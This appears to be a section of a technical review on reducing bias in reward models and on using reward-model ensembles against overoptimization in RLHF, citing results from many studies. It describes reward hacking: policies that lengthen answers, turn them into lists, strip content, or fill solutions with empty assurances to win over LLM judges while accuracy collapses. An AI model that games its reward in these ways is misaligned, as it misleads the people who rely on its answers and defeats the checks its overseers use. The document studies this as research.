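An experiment on stated confidence shows this loss. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. At one and a half times full strength, it was close to zero for both models. A developer therefore needs answers of known correctness to choose the removal strength α.

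The method worked poorly on sycophancy, one of the main reasons to look inside the network. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to the user's question. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly without a suggestion, it gave the higher score to agreement with a wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. They then projected out the direction that separated agreement from disagreement.

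For Skywork-Qwen-8B on the BigBench questions, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong without a suggestion, the rate at which a right suggestion led it to the correct answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on the maths questions, the rate at which right suggestions helped fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, and agreement with wrong suggestions rose.

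Fein and colleagues ran a further test that suggests why. They trained classifiers, using only the activations, to distinguish agreement with a user who was right from agreement with one who was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, while classifiers that distinguished long answers from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1.00. If the two kinds of agreement are barely distinguishable in the activations, no projection can remove one and keep the other. They conclude that length, hedging and position in a list are simple enough for a linear correction, but that sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models are not.

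### Editing neurons and sparse features

A difference of averages can mix the bias with other properties, so two groups tried more selective edits in earlier layers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, 2026) looked for individual neurons that track a bias. They measured each answer's length, its overlap in wording with the prompt, and how many paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers it had. They correlated every neuron's activation with each of these five features on 500 examples from RewardBench, then selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations.

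When the reward model scores a new answer, the method fixes these neurons at their median values from the 500 examples. Those neurons can then no longer make one answer score differently from another, though the score still responds to everything else in the answer. The researchers chose how many neurons to fix for each feature by trying 100 combinations on the same 500 examples. They fixed 21,500 neurons (1.7%) in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 1,900 (0.085%) in the larger FsfairX. All five features are countable, so these experiments do not show that the method can handle sycophancy or confidence.

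Fixing the neurons raised accuracy only slightly. On the remaining RewardBench pairs, GRM rose from 88.96% to 89.13% and FsfairX from 86.68% to 86.80%, while LOWESS raised FsfairX to 90.08%. The argument for fixing the neurons is that it avoids a trade-off. LOWESS made FsfairX more accurate when the shorter answer was right (77.9% to 86.0%) but less accurate when the longer answer was right (95.1% to 93.5%). Fixing the neurons improved accuracy in both cases, but only by about 0.1 points, and it left most of the bias in place.

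Shinoda and colleagues report one clear failure. When the correct answer had fewer paragraphs than the wrong one, accuracy should have risen after the correction, but it fell from 90.7% to 89.6% for GRM and from 75.6% to 74.9% for FsfairX. They suspect that the corrections for different features interfere with one another.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, worked with sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network with two parts. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder D reconstructs h from that list. Training minimizes

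‖h − D(z)‖² + γ · (sum of the absolute values in z)

where γ sets how strongly training favours lists with few active features. A feature often responds to one recognizable pattern. One in the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

The researchers used autoencoders that others had trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the language model behind their six reward models. A language model wrote 500 answers in Markdown and then removed the formatting without changing the words. For each autoencoder feature, the researchers computed how much its activation differed between the two versions, and favoured features whose difference was large and consistent. They set the top ten features to zero, decoded the result and passed it on in place of the original activation. They worked only in the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reconstructed later activations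 poorly. Even in those layers, reconstruction alone shifted scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 points.

They tested the method on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles. Across the six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points on easy ones, where the correct answer has the better formatting, and by 1.0 point where both have the same style. The fall on easy comparisons is partly expected, since the models could previously use formatting to pick the correct answer. The fall on same-style comparisons means the models became slightly worse at judging content. Features found on one reward model also worked less well on others. When transferred to Tulu, they raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered it on easy ones from 91.9% to 54.2%.

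Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary because a simpler edit reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That edit subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the activations of every answer, including answers with no formatting. It reversed the bias in two of the reward models, with about 81% accuracy on hard comparisons and 20% on easy ones. A projection instead subtracts only as much of the direction as an answer contains, so the result is little evidence against linear probes at the last layer.

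### Choosing corrections for each dataset

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) again worked on the reward head, and studied which biases to correct for a given set of answers. They covered seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Their method needs far more data than the others, with 53,678 preference pairs to learn the corrections and 13,172 to set their strength.

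They first trained an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder, in which one feature stands for each attribute. The length feature, for example, had to follow differences in word count and to rise or fall when a rewrite lengthened or shortened an answer. The covariance C between the activations and an attribute's feature then gave the direction to remove:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C

This is the projection described above, with C rescaled to length 1 and λ in place of α. For each attribute, they chose the λ that changed scores most while lowering accuracy on the second set of pairs by at most two points. Given new answers, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly each one varies with the score and how much correcting for it would change the score, then applies up to four corrections. This step needs no preference labels.

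Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for superficial biases. It also rose from 32.8% to 50.8% on 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. Training the reward models further on altered data improved accuracy less on all three.

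However, these tests cannot reveal overcorrection. A reward model that simply preferred short, plain answers would do very well on the Arena pairs, and a preference for plain formatting would also help on the hard comparisons. Liu and colleagues did not use RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where Sun and colleagues found losses. The two-point limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against overcorrection. The method also used the test answers to select its corrections, though not the labels showing which answers were preferred.

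### Policies trained on the edited rewards

The evidence for linear probes and SteerRM comes from comparing or selecting existing answers, while Shinoda et al. and Liu et al. also trained policies. Shinoda et al. followed the design of Huang et al.'s DPO experiment and added their own edited scores to the comparison. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, then the plain win rate.

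| Policy and reward model | Raw scores | LOWESS | Fixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with GRM | 37.5% / 47.5% | 39.8% / 47.6% | 41.9% / 50.1% |
| Llama-3-8B with FsfairX | 37.8% / 49.7% | 43.1% / 47.1% | 39.5% / 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B with GRM | 58.8% / 57.2% | 59.9% / 55.6% | 59.2% / 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B with FsfairX | 55.3% / 58.6% | 60.6% / 51.3% | 57.8% / 60.5% |

Fixing the neurons gave a higher plain win rate than LOWESS in all four cases, but LOWESS gave a higher length-controlled win rate in three of them, so which method did better depends largely on whether answers should get credit for being longer. The source of the gains with FsfairX is also unclear, because the longer answer was preferred in 63.2% of its training pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after it, and the policies' answers stayed about as long.

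Liu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train two small policies. The reward came from RM-Mistral-7B, which had shown the largest gains of their five reward models on two of the three benchmarks. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers. Training with the original reward raised Qwen3-4B's mean answer length from 274 to 331 words and its quality rating from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the edited reward, the answers averaged 285 words and the rating was 4.53. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edited reward also gave shorter answers, but the quality rating was almost the same with both rewards (4.01 and 4.02).

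The judge's sycophancy score also fell, from 0.08 to 0.04 for Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.03 for Llama. This is consistent with the failed sycophancy probe, which also reduced agreement with wrong users in several cases. The probe failed because it made the reward model agree less with users who were right, and a lower sycophancy score does not show whether these policies also agree less with those users.

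## The case for using several reward models together

Every correction described so far requires someone to suspect a specific feature, such as length, Markdown or hedging, and then count it or collect examples of it. An ensemble can work without anyone identifying the bias. If only one member has learned to reward an odd feature that nobody has noticed, the other members' scores can dilute or override that error.

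Disagreement among the members can also be a sign that an answer is unlike anything in the training data, and measuring it takes no new labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the smallest models had an average accuracy of 65.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But as RLHF moved a policy away from its starting point, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

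A developer with only one reward model cannot easily tell whether it is safe to optimize against. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimized against five reward models one at a time. The one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

### Aggregation rules

An aggregation rule turns the scores r₁, …, rₖ that k members give an answer into a single score. The common rules are:

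mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

median: the middle score when the k scores are sorted

minimum: min(r₁, …, rₖ)

mean minus spread: r̄ − λ · s, or r̄ − λ · s², where s² = (1/k) · Σ (rⱼ − r̄)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the members' scores, s² is their variance, and λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. The invented scores below show how the rules can differ. Four members give answer A a mediocre score and one greatly overrates it, while all five give answer B a fairly good score.

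| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.3, 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Mean − s | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Mean − 0.5 · s² | 0.88 | 1.39 |

Only the mean prefers A. Averaging shrinks one member's mistake to a fifth of its size, but a policy can still exploit a mistake that is large enough. The minimum gives better protection because one member that does not overrate the answer is enough to keep its score down. However, one member can also give a good answer a low score. The minimum also becomes more pessimistic as members are added. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the centre of their distribution, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

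The choice between standard deviation and variance for the penalty matters when the scale of the scores changes. If every score in the table were ten times as large, the mean and the standard deviation would grow tenfold, and mean − s would rank the answers as before. The variance would grow a hundredfold, so with the same λ the penalty for disagreement would be ten times as large relative to the mean. Coste and colleagues used the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues used the standard deviation.

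### A common zero point

All the rules except the mean need members whose scores share a zero point, because each member j's scores for a prompt x include an arbitrary constant Cⱼ(x). In the mean, these constants combine into a single constant, which cannot change the order of the answers. But when the constants lie far apart, the minimum always comes from the member with the lowest constant, and the other members' scores have no effect.

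The constants also distort the spread. Write each score as rⱼ = Cⱼ + eⱼ, where eⱼ is member j's score without its constant. Across the members,

s² = Var(C) + Var(e) + 2 · Cov(C, e)

The first term is the same for every answer to the prompt, and the second is the disagreement that the rule is supposed to penalize. The covariance is unwanted because it increases the penalty for answers favoured by members that happen to have high constants.

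The term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the training loss removes most of this problem. Let a pair of answers have the scores m + d/2 and m − d/2, so that m is their midpoint and d the margin between them. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on d. The extra term becomes

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² = 4η · m²

and is smallest at m = 0, whatever the margin. Training can therefore move the midpoint to zero without changing the margin, and members trained in this way end up with roughly the same zero. The weight η has to stay small, since otherwise a pair of two good answers and a pair of two bad ones would be pushed towards the same midpoint.

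The Bradley-Terry model also gives the members a common unit, because a given difference between two answers' scores implies the same probability of preferring the higher-scored answer in every member. In practice, one member may make more confident predictions than another and spread its scores more widely, and the extra term does not correct this difference in spread. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source, have no free constant and need no such adjustment.

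### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using the setup of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of data and models for RLHF research. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators in such work typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

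They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters, and some used 7 million or 1.3 billion. They compared single proxies with three ways of combining the proxies' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

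In the best-of-n experiments, n went up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 by the usual formula. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on A100 processors. With clean labels, the final gold score under all three rules was up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75% (70% in the abstract). The gold score never fell as n increased when the rule was the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

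The ensembles worked less well under PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss in the final gold score. A single proxy reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold score. With the ensembles, the gold score stayed close to its best value even in a run of 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

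The two penalties complement each other because a KL penalty discourages any move away from the initial policy, including moves that improve the answers, while a variance penalty discourages answers on which the ensemble members disagree. Consistent with this, in PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimized their mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty.

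Coste and colleagues also compared the final answers prompt by prompt. The table gives the share of comparisons with noisy labels in which the answer obtained with the ensemble had a higher gold score than the one obtained with a single proxy.

| Size of each proxy | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
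| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging alone gave most of the benefit in best-of-n selection, but under PPO the variance penalty added considerably more. The PPO figures vary by three to four points depending on which single proxy they are compared with, so small differences between them mean little.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth model added little in most cases. The value of λ hardly mattered within a reasonable range. Ensembles still helped when the proxies were larger, when they had more training data, and when 35% of the labels were wrong, so a developer can combine ensembles with the usual ways of improving a reward model.

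The sample answers are less reassuring. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty avoided most of the repetition, but one placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 15 miles south of the centre. These are only examples from a small policy, but they show that policies trained with either rule could still state falsehoods confidently.

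### Why this setup suits ensembles

In this experiment the gold model defines what a good answer is, so the data leave out an important source of shared error. When human annotators slightly favour long answers, every reward model trained on their labels can learn the same preference, which makes it a shared error. If the gold model scores long answers higher, that preference is part of the true reward, and a proxy that learns it is correct. The labels that Coste and colleagues flipped at random do not replace this missing error, because random flips, unlike many human mistakes, favour no particular feature.

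The choice of members also limits what the comparison can detect. All five proxies started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels, a quarter of which were wrong, so errors from either source affect a single proxy as much as the ensemble. The improvement over a single proxy therefore measures only the errors that change with the random seed. These were probably large, since most of the proxies were tiny by current standards and so many labels were wrong. A falling gold score could still have revealed an error that all the members shared, but only if the gold model did not share it too.

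None of this undermines the finding that ensembles remove errors specific to individual models with little effort and without anyone having to identify them. But the experiment was very unlikely to show that shared errors matter. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference labels and also tried ensemble members from different pretraining runs, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

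### How well disagreement predicts error

A variance penalty helps only if the members disagree most where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested directly whether they do in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, a year and a half before Coste and colleagues, and got a largely negative result. They fine-tuned each member from the same pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people preferred. Each member had a newly initialized last layer and trained on a different random half of the data, with each example counted twice.

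The first test was active learning, in which the reward model is used to choose which examples people label. If disagreement between ensemble members shows where their training is lacking, labelling the pairs on which they disagree most should improve them more than labelling random pairs. The method repeatedly drew 16 pairs and requested a label for the most promising one, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen pairs.

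This could have had other causes. For instance, all pairs might have been about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore measured how well the ensemble's disagreement tracked its error. They trained one reward model on the full set of human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they knew exactly how far its predictions were off for each pair. The rank correlation between the variance among the members' predictions and the size of the ensemble's error was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to 0.36 with 42. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.

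Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but members that stay close to the same model also stay close to each other. They suggest training several smaller language models from scratch, or building uncertainty into pretraining. Selecting examples by disagreement had often helped in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where the networks had no common pretraining.

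The two results are compatible. Gleave and Irving tested ordinary pairs of summaries without optimizing a policy, while Coste and colleagues applied strong optimization, which favors the answers that some member overrates most. Disagreement between members may expose these extreme errors even if it is a poor guide to ordinary ones. Agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right than disagreement is that it is wrong, because members with a common origin can share the same error.

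### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one, but the members can reduce this by sharing most of their network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three linear output layers, each giving its own score. In PPO against a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters, this network reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models.

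Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, let the members differ more. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction, so member n uses W + BₙAₙ, where Bₙ and Aₙ are narrow matrices with few parameters. Training five members adjusted only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Plain LoRA members were too similar, so the researchers stacked the matrices Aₙ and rewarded a high nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values, relative to the stack's overall size. This ratio is larger when the members' matrices point in different directions. The main result is that optimizing the mean of this more diverse ensemble still led to marked overoptimization on a summarization task, but subtracting a multiple of the standard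 deviation from the mean removed it. The penalized ensemble also reached higher gold scores than standard RLHF on both summarization and question answering. Zhai and colleagues note that the penalty can make the policy too cautious, because it also discourages unfamiliar answers that are good.

Weight averaging goes further and leaves only one network to run. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and then average their parameters:

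θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_M) / M

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless one. It works here because networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to be linearly connected, meaning that the networks on the straight line between them also perform well. When the members differ little, the averaged network's score is close to the mean of their scores. Ramé and colleagues report that, on summarization, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Using one network instead of several saves computation, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. The method also depends on the shared pretraining that Gleave and Irving blamed for the members' lack of diversity.

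The gain from weight averaging may depend on how different the averaged models are. Xue (2025), in *PIRA*, used a weaker form of the method, averaging three checkpoints from the same training run. This raised mean accuracy over six preference datasets by only 0.2 to 1.2 points, depending on the base model. But the main purpose of weight averaging is resistance to optimization, which accuracy on fixed pairs does not directly measure.

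A more recent method creates the variety inside one network during training. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) replaces each of the selected feed-forward layers with eight copies, called "experts". One expert processes every token, with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router chooses which of the other seven share the remaining weight. After training on preference data, the method merges each set of experts into a single layer by weighted averaging, using 1,000 preference pairs to set the weights of the seven routed experts. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four for an ensemble of four. Scoring a batch of answers took 382 milliseconds, the same as for an ordinary reward model, compared with 1,544 for the ensemble.

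Fu and Xue also report better policies. In PPO with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles and WARM when training had used four or six of the routed experts per token. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' answers, the policy from the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble's policy, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. It won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against the minimum, and won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against the variance penalty. The four-expert version lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won.

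In these comparisons, the mean was the strongest of the three ensemble rules, but it was the weakest under PPO in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse than their other rules. The best aggregation rule therefore seems to depend on the data and the reward models, so a developer has to test it for each application. Fu and Xue's reward models were also weak. Their ordinary model chose the preferred answer in only 44.6% of pairs on a helpfulness test, which is worse than guessing, and the merged six-expert model reached 57.6%. During PPO, the merged model's gold score still peaked and then declined, although it stayed well above the ordinary model's. The gold model was trained on the same human preference data as the reward models being tested, so it could share any bias in those labels.

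## The evidence that ensembles keep the errors their members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles using preference labels from humans rather than from a gold model. They tried to make the members as different as possible, then examined the optimized answers by hand. In most comparisons, the ensembles produced better policies than single reward models did, but these policies still exploited several errors that the ensemble had not averaged out.

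### Separate pretraining runs

Gleave and Irving had suspected that ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, again varying the seed, and built two kinds of five-member ensemble. A pretraining ensemble takes one reward model from each pretraining run, while the members of a fine-tuning ensemble all come from the same pretraining run.

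Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as an assistant in a dialogue, had human preference data. The third was to summarize news articles without contradicting them. Its reward models were trained on examples of whether one text follows from another, so they scored only whether a summary was consistent with its article.

The researchers used two models to evaluate the resulting policies. One was a larger T5 reward model, which predicted human choices between Reddit summaries with 79.5% accuracy, compared with an average of 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. It was trained on the same labels as the ensemble members, so it could have learned the same errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on these preferences, to choose between answers from the trained policy and the starting policy.

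### What the ensembles gained

The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs but differed more on optimized answers. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, its pick scored 2.21 points higher on average than a single random summary. The gain was 89% as large when other reward models from the same pretraining run scored the selected summaries, and only 76% as large when models from other runs did. Two models from the same run picked the same summary out of 16 for 57% of the posts, compared with 40% for two models from different runs. Reward models that share a pretraining run therefore tend to overrate the same answers. This was as clear in larger models as in small ones.

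The table gives win rates for best-of-n selection with the mean as the aggregation rule. A win means the larger T5 model scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
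| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining the members separately at least roughly doubled the benefit of an ensemble in most comparisons. On Reddit summaries, however, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model did as well as an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the ensembles' selections were also preferred to those of single reward models on both tasks, but separate pretraining had a significant advantage only on the summaries.

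Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point, and the scores sometimes fell. In dialogue with the smallest reward models, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger T5 model's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretraining ensemble. The T5 scores showed no such decline for pretraining ensembles whose members had 770 million parameters or more.

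Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 to evaluate only the policies trained with the largest reward models. For these policies, the PaLM 2 win rates fell as the KL divergence grew, showing more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator's results did. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overstate a policy's quality.

### Errors that survived the ensemble

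The researchers then looked for ways the optimized answers had come to differ from both the starting policy's answers and the preference data. They found five and followed each through training with the pretraining ensemble and with each of its members separately.

In dialogue, the policy increasingly answered in lists. By the end of training, about half of its answers contained one, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Three of the five reward models produced the same result when used alone, and averaging their scores with those of the other two did not prevent it. The human labels don't easily explain this, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. A developer who had searched the labels for biases before training would probably have missed this one.

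Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post. Every member of the ensemble drove up the length. Here the preferred summaries in the labeled data were also longer than the rejected ones and copied more, but only slightly.

The news summaries became shorter and lost most of their specific content, which the researchers measured by counting the numbers in the summaries. A summary that claims very little is unlikely to contradict the article, and all five members rewarded such summaries. Ensembles also brought little improvement on this task, and pretraining the members separately hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy. A length penalty, which might have helped with the Reddit summaries, would have made these worse.

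This part of the study shows that the optimized answers moved far beyond anything the human labels had favoured, and that optimizing against the ensemble shifted answers in the same direction as optimizing against its members. It does not measure how much quality the policies lost, because nobody rated the lists or the long summaries for it, and some readers may well prefer a list.

### Why the members agreed

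Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members disagree most about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in fitting can change which side an answer falls on. For answers much longer or more list-like than any in the training pairs, each member has to extrapolate, and all of them may extend the same trend.

Suppose five reward models give a short summary the same score, then add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points when it doubles in length without getting better. The mean rises by 1.0 and the minimum by 0.8. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.14, so the mean minus one standard deviation still rises by 0.86, and the penalty weight λ would have to exceed 7 to cancel the gain. The members disagree more about the long summary than the short one, yet all score it higher. Disagreement can therefore grow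 during training, as it did in these experiments, while the policy keeps exploiting a shared bias towards length. If all five had added exactly 1.0, they would not have disagreed at all, and Afrin and Shihab point out that disagreement carries no information about such an error.

The explanation is plausible, and earlier research had found that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not test the explanation separately, for instance by measuring how disagreement changes with distance from the preference data. They expect the same weakness in other uncertainty estimates that ignore this distance, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. They recommend work on methods that explicitly account for this distance.

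### Why the synthetic experiment looked better

Coste and colleagues reported that conservative rules for combining ensemble members' scores, together with a small KL penalty, stopped overoptimization in reinforcement learning. Their result differs from the evidence that ensembles keep shared errors partly because every member can learn the same mistake from human labels, while a gold model's labels are correct by definition.

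The two studies also differed in how the policies were trained. Coste and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the gold score throughout a run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each weight of the KL penalty until each policy roughly converged, which meant 20,000 steps for the two preference tasks. A policy halfway through a run may not yet produce the highest-scoring answers available at its current KL divergence, so the reward model's errors can look milder than they would after longer training.

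The third difference is that Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the answers. They could not have detected a problem with the Reddit summaries from the scores alone. The summaries doubled in length in the run with the weakest KL penalty, and the larger T5 model, used as the evaluator, scored that run's policy at 2.04, the highest for any policy trained with the mean of that pretraining ensemble. Either the longer summaries were better, or the evaluator had the same bias as the ensemble's members.

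All these reward models are small and old by the standards of 2026. No one appears to have repeated the full experiment with current reward models, although Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models. The closest later check is a side result in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used four reward models that differed only in their random seed. With a penalty for disagreement among the members, the policy's answers still grew almost to the maximum length, as with ordinary PPO. Using the lowest of the four scores kept them shorter. This agrees with the earlier finding on length, but the members all shared one pretrained model, so the result is not evidence about separate pretraining.

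### Language models as evaluators

More recent evidence comes from prompting language models to judge answers, which developers increasingly do instead of using trained reward models. An ensemble of these judges can combine models from different companies, with different architectures and training data, so one would expect their errors to overlap less than those of five T5 models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used as its reward the logarithm of the probability that a judge would reply "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, was trained this way on the GSM8K maths problems, with the policy acting as its own judge. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the same as with rewards based on the true answers. When training continued well past that point, the reward kept rising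 while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then added three judges from other developers (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo) and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had found phrases that most of the judges accepted. This failure is more striking because averaging logarithms gives a dissenting judge a lot of influence. If three judges put the chance of a correct answer at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the plain average is 75%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 31%. However, the judges were small, one was the policy itself, and the training loss had no KL penalty to hold the policy back.

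A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every judge does. Zhou (2026) tested this rule in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using a Qwen3 policy that judged its own GSM8K answers and trained on the resulting preferences. The policy answered without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%, but the share of its answers that it accepted as correct rose from 72% to 94%. Zhou then had Llama and Gemma models judge the same answers. The three judges unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training. After training, they accepted 55% in the mildest of three runs and 65% on average across the runs. Using the strict ensemble as the training reward did not solve the problem.

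Much of that 55% reflects how lenient each judge was. After training, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so all three would have accepted about 47% of them even if their errors had been independent. The rise in all three rates is stronger evidence of shared errors, because the policy had trained against only one judge. When the policy could reason step by step, it answered most questions correctly, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was 9 percentage points instead of 74.

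Judges can also share the opposite error and reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. They set the judges' thresholds so strictly that only 35% of the untrained policy's answers passed. At these thresholds, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

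A majority vote of five judges did not help. The untrained policy answered twelve training questions about former states correctly, and the vote rejected ten or eleven of those answers. On new questions, the policies trained with the vote refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known before training. Single judges had caused refusal rates of 53% to 82% for Qwen and 89% to 98% for Llama, so for Qwen the vote did worse than any judge tested alone. The vote did not help because the judges' mistakes overlapped. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

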